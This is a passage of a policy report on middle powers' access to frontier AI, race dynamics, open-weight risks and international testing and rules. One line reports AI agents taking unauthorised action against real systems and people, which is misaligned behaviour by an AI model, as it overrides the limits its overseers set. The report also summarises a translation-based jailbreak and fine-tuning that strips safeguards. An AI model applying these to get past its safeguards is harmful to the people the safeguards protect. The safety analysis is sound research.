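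The government also needs chips and staff ready for an emergency, and software that can switch to the open model without breaking. A hospital could test this by using the open model for one day each month and checking whether its results are good enough. Public computing centres and teams like the one behind Apertus would be useful then, even if their own models never reached the frontier.

### What trusted-partner status is worth

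Trusted-partner status gives selected users early or continued access to models that a developer doesn't offer to everyone. So far, American companies and officials have mostly granted it to individual organisations. Anthropic required its foreign Mythos partners to meet security standards, which is a sensible way to keep a hacking tool away from criminals. But the status didn't protect them from the June order, because that order depended on nationality.

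Status for a whole country would cover more people, but its value would depend on the terms of the agreement. These could exempt allies from emergency orders, or require the US government to consult them before issuing one. They could also let existing customers keep using a model while officials investigate a problem. Without such terms, a trusted country would only be among the first to regain access. The US government might reasonably refuse a complete exemption, since it would want to be able to act quickly if a model turned out to be dangerous.

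Allies can still argue that keeping them on good terms serves American interests. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might bring short-term leverage but encourage allies to rely less on American AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that America's lead gives it only a short and probably shrinking period to shape how AI spreads. Allies' bargaining position may therefore improve as good alternatives appear.

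### American and Chinese offers

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help governments build local data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services. In return, OpenAI expected partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project. Two months later, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, which government loans and guarantees could support. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, includes Japan, South Korea, the UK, Israel and India.

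China's most attractive offer is its companies' open-weight models. Huawei also sells chips, cloud services and data-centre equipment abroad, and China has proposed an international AI cooperation organisation.

| Offer | What a country gets | What it gives up or risks | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Countries | Local data centres and an adapted ChatGPT | Investment, and reliance on one developer | A decision by OpenAI or a US order |
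| American export packages | Chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together | Reliance on American suppliers and export rules | A US order |
| Pax Silica | A place in American-led chip supply chains | Pressure to stay out of rival projects | A political dispute with the US |
| Chinese open models | Free weights to run and adapt | Possible political bias, and the cost of running the model | Nothing for downloaded weights, but companies can stop releasing new ones |
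| Huawei equipment | Computing hardware that doesn't come from American companies | Reliance on China, and possible American pressure | A Chinese decision or a shortage of chips |

The American offers give access to better models and far more chips, while the Chinese models leave users more independent once downloaded. China is much weaker in hardware, and Huawei makes too few chips for many large customers to rely on it.

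None of the American offers reliably protects a country from an export order. Pax Silica covers supply chains rather than access to models, and its members lost Fable and Mythos like everyone else. A country can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips and buy access to Claude or ChatGPT for harder tasks. This combination is probably best for many governments, although the State Department's draft warning about "duplicative initiatives" suggests Washington may try to make such combinations harder.

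### Bargain or build?

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They think these countries were never going to win the race to build the best models. A health service can use an American model to cut waiting times now, whereas a national model might arrive years later and still be worse.

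Bargaining for access would cost far less than building a frontier model. Leicht estimates that a group of allies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive one, about 140 times the public money South Korea has planned for its frontier programme. If a group of governments instead subsidised electricity for five gigawatts of American data centres at €30 per megawatt-hour, the sites would use about 44 million megawatt-hours a year. The subsidy would cost €1.3 billion a year, roughly a hundredth of the annual cost of building.

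Leicht considers a model of their own the allies' only complete protection against American restrictions, and rich allies could afford to spend $500 billion between them on building one. His doubts are mainly political. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a project with no clear customers, and Washington could obstruct it by withholding chips or coding tools.

In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects the whole approach. Caffarra, a competition economist who founded an initiative to promote European technology, attacks Leicht's newer proposal that European manufacturers combine their data and expertise with American models. In her view, what matters is who controls the combined system and captures the profit. She expects the result to be "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory."

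Her worry would apply, for example, to a German machine maker that gives an American developer its production data and redesigns its factory around the developer's model. Five years later, switching would be slow and expensive, so the developer could raise its price. It might also have learned enough to work with the German company's competitors. According to Caffarra's summary, Leicht answers that each side would need the other too much to break the deal.

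That answer is too optimistic if the manufacturer has only one possible supplier. If the manufacturer can move its data and software to another American model or an open one, the developer has much less power to raise prices. Governments could require that such transfers be possible as a condition of any subsidy. Caffarra is right that access alone won't produce a fair share of the profits, but a continent can protect its manufacturers without building every part of the system.

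Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models rather than match American scale. She questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost, though her argument is weakest for cyberdefence.

For most countries, adopting foreign frontier models is very likely a better use of public money than trying to build one, as long as they also pay for a tested fallback. A rich country can also train a model like Apertus, which costs far less than trying to reach the frontier. The case for building a frontier model becomes stronger if open models fall much further behind or Washington repeatedly restricts access, but by then a newcomer would probably have more ground to make up. In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman describes smaller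 nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

### Access without a say

If every French hospital had a guaranteed right to use Fable, many more people would benefit from it, but the hospitals would still have no say in how it worked. Anthropic decides which questions Fable passes to an older model. When Anthropic launched Fable, it also required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A hospital that dislikes either rule can complain or use another product.

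The US government also gained influence over the models as a condition of restoring access. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). These terms may well make the models safer, but foreign customers had no part in negotiating them. The Commerce Department can also reimpose its controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

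Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the UK had no vote on the order that cut off its citizens' access. An access agreement could give foreign governments more influence if it let them help set safety standards or challenge a restriction. An agreement that only guarantees supply would leave those decisions with the developer and the US government.

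## Whether more frontier developers make AI safer

A middle power with its own frontier developer would decide how at least one of the best models works, which it couldn't do with only a guaranteed right to use Claude or ChatGPT. Supporters of public-interest AI often argue that more developers would also make AI safer. Economists who model the race between AI companies mostly conclude the opposite, because each serious competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The two groups are partly talking about different dangers, since a new developer could make it harder for one company or government to abuse its power while making a catastrophic accident more likely.

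### The case for more developers

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan to rig an election. If AI systems did these jobs, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need that cooperation. A monopoly on the most capable AI would therefore be dangerous even if the technology worked as intended.

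Abecassis and colleagues worry about a similar imbalance between countries. States that control frontier models could copy sensitive data from users abroad, build their own values into models that other countries rely on, or develop cyberattacks that conventional defences can't stop. They think a project with several member governments would be less likely to withhold its technology from everyone else, because members with different interests would struggle to agree to do so.

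More developers make AI safer only if the new ones are reasonably accountable. A second frontier model gives courts, journalists and foreign governments an alternative if the owner of the first abuses it. But every new developer could abuse its own model. If an interior ministry ran a frontier model, the world might be a little safer from domination by a single company, but the ministry's citizens would be in more danger.

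A public developer might also have better incentives than a company. Many of AI's harms fall on people other than the developer and its customers, so companies have too little reason to prevent them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A company that delays a release for more testing can also lose customers to a less careful rival. A public developer has no shareholders and could more easily wait, though a minister might press it to release a model before an election.

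Having a variety of models can also improve safety. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) warn that if organisations in finance or healthcare rely on a few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. A model that a French or Japanese team trained independently might not share the flaw, but a national model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen would probably inherit a flaw in Qwen. This is a reason to train models from scratch, even though adapting an existing one is cheaper and suits most countries.

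Finally, outsiders can do more research and testing on open-weight models than on closed ones, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges. With a fully open model like Apertus, they can also examine the training data.

### The race to the precipice

The classic argument against adding developers comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

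A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0 and finds losing as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, e is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Losing would be worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

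If each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, averaging over all possible leads gives:

expected safety = [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)] / [e(n+1)]

The chance of disaster is 1 minus this number. Two teams with e = 1 have an expected safety of 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 67%. A third team reduces expected safety to 1/4 and raises the chance of disaster to 75%. If the three teams have an enmity of only 0.5, expected safety is (1 − 0.5^4) / (0.5 × 4), or 0.47, and the chance of disaster falls to 53%. The same formula gives the other figures here:

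| Teams | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 38% |

Extra rivals add risk at every level of enmity because they shrink the leader's average lead, from 1/3 with two teams to 1/4 with three. But sharing the gains, which lowers enmity, can reduce risk by more than removing a rival does. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1.

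Countries could share in the gains from AI without adding a competitor. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies that promise to share any extraordinary profits. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that investors worldwide own shares in the companies that build AGI. If South Korea's pension fund owned part of OpenAI, South Koreans would lose less when OpenAI beat a Korean developer. They might still have no say in what OpenAI did, since founders can keep control of the votes, as Anthropic's founders have.

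A developer far behind the leaders changes little in this model. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.6 and e = 1, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. A newcomer with a capability of 0.2 has no effect, but one at 0.8 makes the leader cut its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%. On this reasoning, Apertus does not make the race more dangerous, but a multinational partnership would if it succeeded in reaching the frontier.

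That could change if the newcomer cared less about winning. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also works when teams differ. If the newcomer at 0.8 is a public developer with e = 0.2, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without provoking it. The private runner-up at 0.6 still limits the leader to 0.3, so the public developer does not change the danger. A government would probably care more than this about losing to a foreign company, since national prestige is often part of the reason for building a model.

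The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If capability counts for twice as much and ranges from 0 to 2, two teams with e = 1 have a 42% chance of disaster and three have a 53% chance. Extra teams can even lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. With capabilities from 0 to 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more opponents. Frontier companies publish test results and watch one another closely, so the version in which teams know each other's capabilities is probably more realistic.

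### Where later models disagree

Later work mostly agrees that more competitors add risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, so it counts a third of that danger when there are three labs and a quarter when there are four.

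Gan assumes that three racing labs would need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan estimates that a common limit on research would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Both assumptions come from a published scenario, so the results are only an illustration.

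The models differ on how much a cautious public developer could achieve. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety first could make private competitors more careful. In Gan's model, rivals only partly follow when one lab slows down, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that applied to every lab. A public project would also have to be a serious contender before competitors reacted to it. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach, but the Swiss model, Apertus, is too far from the frontier to affect how fast OpenAI works.

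Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can improve safety when there are only a few firms, because each can afford to spend more on both safety and speed. That is a reason to prefer one well-funded partnership to several struggling national champions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Belfield's plan for an allied project includes a stage for absorbing the remaining teams. If a joint developer replaced separate attempts in South Korea, Japan and France, the race would have two fewer potential entrants.

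Researchers disagree more about whether greater danger would by itself make companies careful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause as they watch each other. Both race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the catastrophe would be. The results differ largely because the models make different assumptions about what a company can achieve by waiting. A company has a reason to pause if doing so lowers the risk and its rival responds, but not if the rival will cause the same disaster anyway.

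Models also disagree about developers that are trying to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close follower is dangerous but a distant one is irrelevant. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, finds that a very hostile state just behind the leader will cut corners to gain an advantage, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A moderately hostile or much weaker state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Canada or Japan competing with the United States would belong in the moderate group, so their project would probably add risk only after they had caught up.

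There is some experimental evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a two-player race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices.

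This is fairly weak evidence about AI companies. The researchers found the effect in an exploratory analysis after both of their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer's mistake could harm everyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can be dangerous even if none of them is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects the rest. Each acts on their own judgement, so a harmful action happens if even one person wrongly thinks it is good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

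If each of n developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a harmful model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^n, or 23% with five developers and 40% with ten. If the same 5% chance applies to each new generation of models, five developers that each release four generations would have a 64% chance of at least one harmful release.

These figures overstate the effect if developers tend to make the same mistakes. If they all used the same tests and always reached the same verdict, ten developers would be no more likely to release a harmful model than one. The true effect is probably between zero and these figures, because developers share many methods but differ in how much risk they accept.

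The way developers make decisions matters as much as their number. Suppose five developers had to vote on each release and needed a majority to approve it. At least three would have to be wrong at once for a harmful release to pass. With the same 5% error rate, the chance of that is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single developer acting alone. Several governments that share control of one model and vote on its release could therefore be safer than one company, but they would be more dangerous if each had its own model. However, a vote can also block useful releases.

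*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, disputes the common use of the curse as an argument to stop people from acting. Acting alone can be valuable, as when one company publishes evidence of a danger that its competitors would rather keep quiet. But the company can correct its report if it is wrong, whereas nobody can take back a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this irreversibility as a main reason to study, before releasing an open model, who might misuse it. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable and Mythos within hours in June 2026.

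### Misuse of open weights

The curse matters most for public developers that publish their weights. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that training a model on a few dozen examples can remove its safeguards in minutes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Users can also disable external protections such as content filters. *Open Technical Problems* reports that newer methods can make models resist learning harmful behaviour from a few examples, but that no available method protects models reliably.

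*The Open-Weight Paradox* nevertheless argues that restricting open weights may undermine safety. It notes that in 2024 researchers used the same kind of attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. This weakens the claim that closed models are safe, but it doesn't show that open and closed models are equally risky. OpenAI can inspect what customers do with its service and close their accounts, whereas developers of open-weight models can no longer see how people use them after release, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

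According to the same framework, misuse of the largest open models is likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because few others have the hardware and expertise to run and alter them. This makes a lone criminal less of a worry than a state or a large gang. But it is less reassuring once someone has released an altered model, because others can download it.

The most immediate risk is probably cyberattacks. In October 2026, a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws became known as "Black October". It led the AI writer Nathan Lambert to reconsider his earlier views on open models and hacking in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders who look harder also find more flaws. Lambert's best guess is that software patching has sped up, with more people and money behind it. The disclosures alone don't show how many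 attackers used open models, or whether closed models would have worked as well.

The risk from a new public developer's release depends mainly on how much it adds to what attackers already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes advanced open models as only several months behind the best closed ones, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate of six months to a year. Defenders can use the better closed models during that time to find and fix flaws. A public model that trails the Chinese open models would not shorten this period, but defenders would lose nearly all of it if a partnership reached the frontier and published its model's weights.

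Governments could therefore support open releases of weaker models and still oppose them at the frontier. British and American agencies have recognised limits on public release as one of the strongest available safeguards, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, but there is no clear procedure for imposing them. A public developer could set its own release rule before training begins, when it has no finished model it is eager to show off.

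### Testing public models and protecting their weights

A public mission doesn't make a model safe. The Apertus team filtered out toxic text and trained its model to follow a charter, but only tests can show how well these precautions work. A model can also pass a test for dangerous abilities because it is weak. Apertus is weak at programming, so it would be little help with hacking even without safeguards. Good results for Apertus would therefore be little evidence that a public model as capable as Mythos would be safe.

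A fairer test would expose a public model and a company's model of similar ability to the same attacks. If a model's weights are open, testers should first remove its safeguards, because attackers will. The Singapore Consensus recommends assessing the worst harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. In such a test, a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon doesn't count in its favor if half an hour of training makes it answer.

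Developers that keep their weights private have to protect them from theft. Abecassis and colleagues note that some closed models have reportedly passed the thresholds at which companies adopt strong protections for national security reasons. Anthropic adopted them for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

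According to Belfield, no company in 2024 met RAND's third security level, which is roughly what it takes to stop criminal gangs or a dishonest employee. Companies may have improved since then, but a new developer would have to build comparable defences from the start. A thief needs only one copy of a frontier model, so the least secure developer largely determines how safe all of them are. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one did would be 23%. A partnership with computers and staff in several countries could easily be the least secure of the five unless its members agreed on security before sharing anything.

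### Would more developers make a slowdown harder?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a study of when competing firms will stop, quotes both men. By September, Amodei was publicly calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had voiced support.

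So far, companies have agreed on safety measures but not on how fast to develop AI. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects no slowdown because the accord sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains just as much by going faster. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%.

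The number of developers wouldn't matter much if they could observe one another perfectly. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at the right moment knows that its rival will see this and stop too, and the argument extends to more than two firms. But if detection takes too long, racing forever can become self-sustaining, and if trust is low enough, every firm races until disaster strikes. Extra developers make trust harder, because a company that is 90% sure each rival will keep a promise can be 81% sure that two rivals will both keep it, but only 59% sure that five all will.

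A public developer could be easier to trust than a private one if it works in the open, as the Apertus team did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that sharing information about capabilities usually makes a race safer, except when a small lead is very likely to decide it. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that ignorance is safest, but sharing information is better suited to an agreement, since nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't see.

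Openness could do even more in theory. According to Gan, if every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real labs publish late and keep some work secret, and one public developer that published everything would mainly help its rivals.

The harder problem is political, because the United States can regulate its own companies but would need another government's consent to limit a frontier developer in France or Japan. Belfield argues that regulators can oversee frontier AI partly because it involves only five to ten very large companies and because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. Each new national developer makes oversight harder. A government that had just spent $20 billion on a computing cluster would also be reluctant to leave it idle.

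### Seeking limits instead of building

Middle powers could instead use their influence to seek limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on building it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning a race and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. It rejects the view, common among supporters of racing, that the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop.

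The argument is particularly strong for middle powers. They have little chance of winning, but a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone. They can also bargain with the leaders. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries. A group of middle powers might, for instance, give up plans for a frontier model in return for guaranteed access to existing ones and help with medical research. The United States would value this deal more if the group could plausibly have built the model, so some early preparation could help the negotiations. When the rewards for winning are large, however, such a deal works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

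A pact between the United States and its allies would do little to restrain China, and middle powers can't impose limits on either leader alone. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies in the chip supply chain give their governments some influence, but using it would be expensive and invite retaliation. A treaty would also have to define what it forbids. Regulators have often used 10^26 training operations as a threshold for closer scrutiny, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer. An effective limit would probably have to cover the computing power used for experiments as well as the final training run.

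Such a limit would still allow most public-interest AI. Training Apertus took far fewer than 10^26 operations, and speech datasets, medical models and translation tools need even less computation. A government could therefore fund all of these and campaign against superintelligence without contradicting itself, but it would find it harder to justify also helping to build a rival to OpenAI.

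## Whether wider participation improves testing and rule-making

Countries that never build a frontier model can still test other people's models and help write the rules for them. Supporters of public-interest AI expect wider participation to improve both. They argue that more testers find more faults, that countries need their own AI to have much influence over the rules, and that rules are more legitimate when more governments help write them. The testing argument has the best evidence, while the influence argument is only partly right. Legitimacy is harder to assess because most governments have so far gained little more than the right to speak.

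### What testers in other languages find

Developers have trained safeguards mostly in English and a few other widely used languages, so a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Zulu. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put 520 harmful requests through Google Translate, gave them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. GPT-4 helped with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but it helped with 79% in at least one of several languages with little online text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the rate may be very different today. All three researchers worked at one American university, which suggests a developer could look for this kind of fault without help from abroad.

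Other faults are harder to find without people who speak the language. In 2025, government testing bodies from eight countries and the EU, led by Singapore, jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both assessed the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied by language and type of harm. The grader's uneven reliability is probably the best reason to include more countries, because an American company can translate a test into Telugu in minutes but can't tell whether the scores are right without people who read Telugu.

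Singapore also ran a red-teaming contest in late 2024, in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries deliberately tried to make AI models produce cultural stereotypes. They tested four models, including Claude and Singapore's own SEA-LION, in English and their own languages. A contest like this reveals stereotypes that a tester in California might not recognise as insulting. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter these stereotypes, because the participants were trying to elicit them.

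Extra testers help most when they work differently. Suppose each institute has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault. Five institutes that test in unrelated ways would together have an 83% chance of finding it, but five that all run the same English tests would still have a 30% chance. Kenya's testers therefore add more by writing their own Kiswahili prompts than by repeating a British test.

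In testing for the most dangerous abilities, skill and early access probably matter more than the number of countries taking part. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites outside evaluators who complain that developers give them days rather than weeks with a model. If they are right, giving an experienced team another month would probably uncover more than adding a tenth team for three days.

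### Influence without a frontier model

Abecassis and colleagues argue in their Blueprint that middle powers need their own advanced AI partly to gain influence over international rules. The EU is the most obvious counterexample. It has no frontier developer, but its AI Act requires companies to test general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (a risk of serious, large-scale harm) and to report serious incidents. Companies that break these rules can face fines. The EU has this power because companies that want European customers have to comply.

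Views differ on how far that power extends beyond Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe one view that companies can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documents only to European customers, because varying the paperwork costs little. Another view is that the EU's code of practice covers the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the European standard becomes the global one. Each view is probably right about different rules. A duty to publish a risk assessment may affect only Europe, but requiring a company to change how it trains its model would usually benefit users in Nairobi as well.

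The EU's influence also has legal and political limits. The detailed code of practice binds only the companies that sign it. The EU has postponed the Act's separate obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Britain has gained influence through expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute, often with British help. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall then said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers'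 on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But the institute can't make a company hand over a model, so it depends on the goodwill of American developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this arrangement is under threat.

Scientific reports can have influence without anyone's permission. Britain provided staff support for the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian researcher. Representatives of thirty countries, including the United States and China, advised them, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The report sorted risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Participants in a private dialogue in July 2026 said these categories now appear in Chinese AI law, according to Tanner and colleagues. If they are right, middle powers helped shape how China classifies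 AI risks. The Singapore Consensus is a more modest example. Singapore brought researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research, which can guide funding but don't oblige any company to act.

Middle powers might also act as intermediaries between the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, so regulators have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. The two great powers can't credibly check each other's claims. A technically capable country with ties to both, such as Singapore, South Korea or India, could certify systems and help make the two sides' rules compatible. Tran expects such countries to delay commitments and side with different powers on different issues to keep that position. The theory is plausible, but a certifier needs access to the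 models, and the British institute's experience suggests that the owners can withdraw it.

The Blueprint's argument is therefore too strong as a general claim about influence, but it is more convincing about control over a particular model. None of these activities let a middle power reverse the American order that cut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026. A government with a frontier developer at home, by contrast, could at least keep that developer's model available to its own citizens.

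### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

In an August 2026 working paper, Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed picture of the rules middle powers have made. They cover 19 countries and territories, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, plus the EU. They read laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026, and included 101 documents that addressed general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They left out military and national security rules.

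The researchers split each document into provisions, usually one for each relevant section. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, how strong the wording was, and whether the document was legally binding. If a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded that too. Claude helped extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked every one against the original document. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

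They found 382 provisions, of which only 85, or 22%, were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding national provision of their own, although EU law applies directly in France and Germany. The number of provisions was a poor guide to their legal force:

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding | What the binding rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|
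| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | Online safety and crime; none binds a model's developer |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | Data protection in one Dubai financial zone |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | None |
| India | 20 | 1 | Online platforms |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | AI developers and operators |

Testing has the widest gap between activity and obligation. Of 136 provisions on testing and checking, six are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, require the company that built a model to test it. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, but its detailed findings include both. Ninety of the 136 provisions let organisations assess themselves, while 30 allow or require an independent assessor. Most don't state what counts as a pass.

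Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to test AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. If the Canadian institute discovered that a model helped users make a nerve agent, it could publish a warning or contact the company, but it could not order the company to change the model. Reporting rules are even weaker. Only three provisions set both a deadline for reporting a serious incident and a penalty for missing it, and one of those applies only to Brazil's courts.

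The two jurisdictions that bind developers also define the most powerful models differently. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, and a model must also be state-of-the-art and meet a test of severity. The EU would therefore presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but South Korea's category would exclude it however capable it was.

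The figures are counts of provisions, so a minor reporting duty weighs as much as a ban. Schwab and colleagues also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which made the EU likely to score well. They studied only what documents require. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's score of zero probably understates the pressure on its suppliers. The low number of duties on developers is more robust because the study looked specifically for such duties.

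### Should middle powers regulate developers at all?

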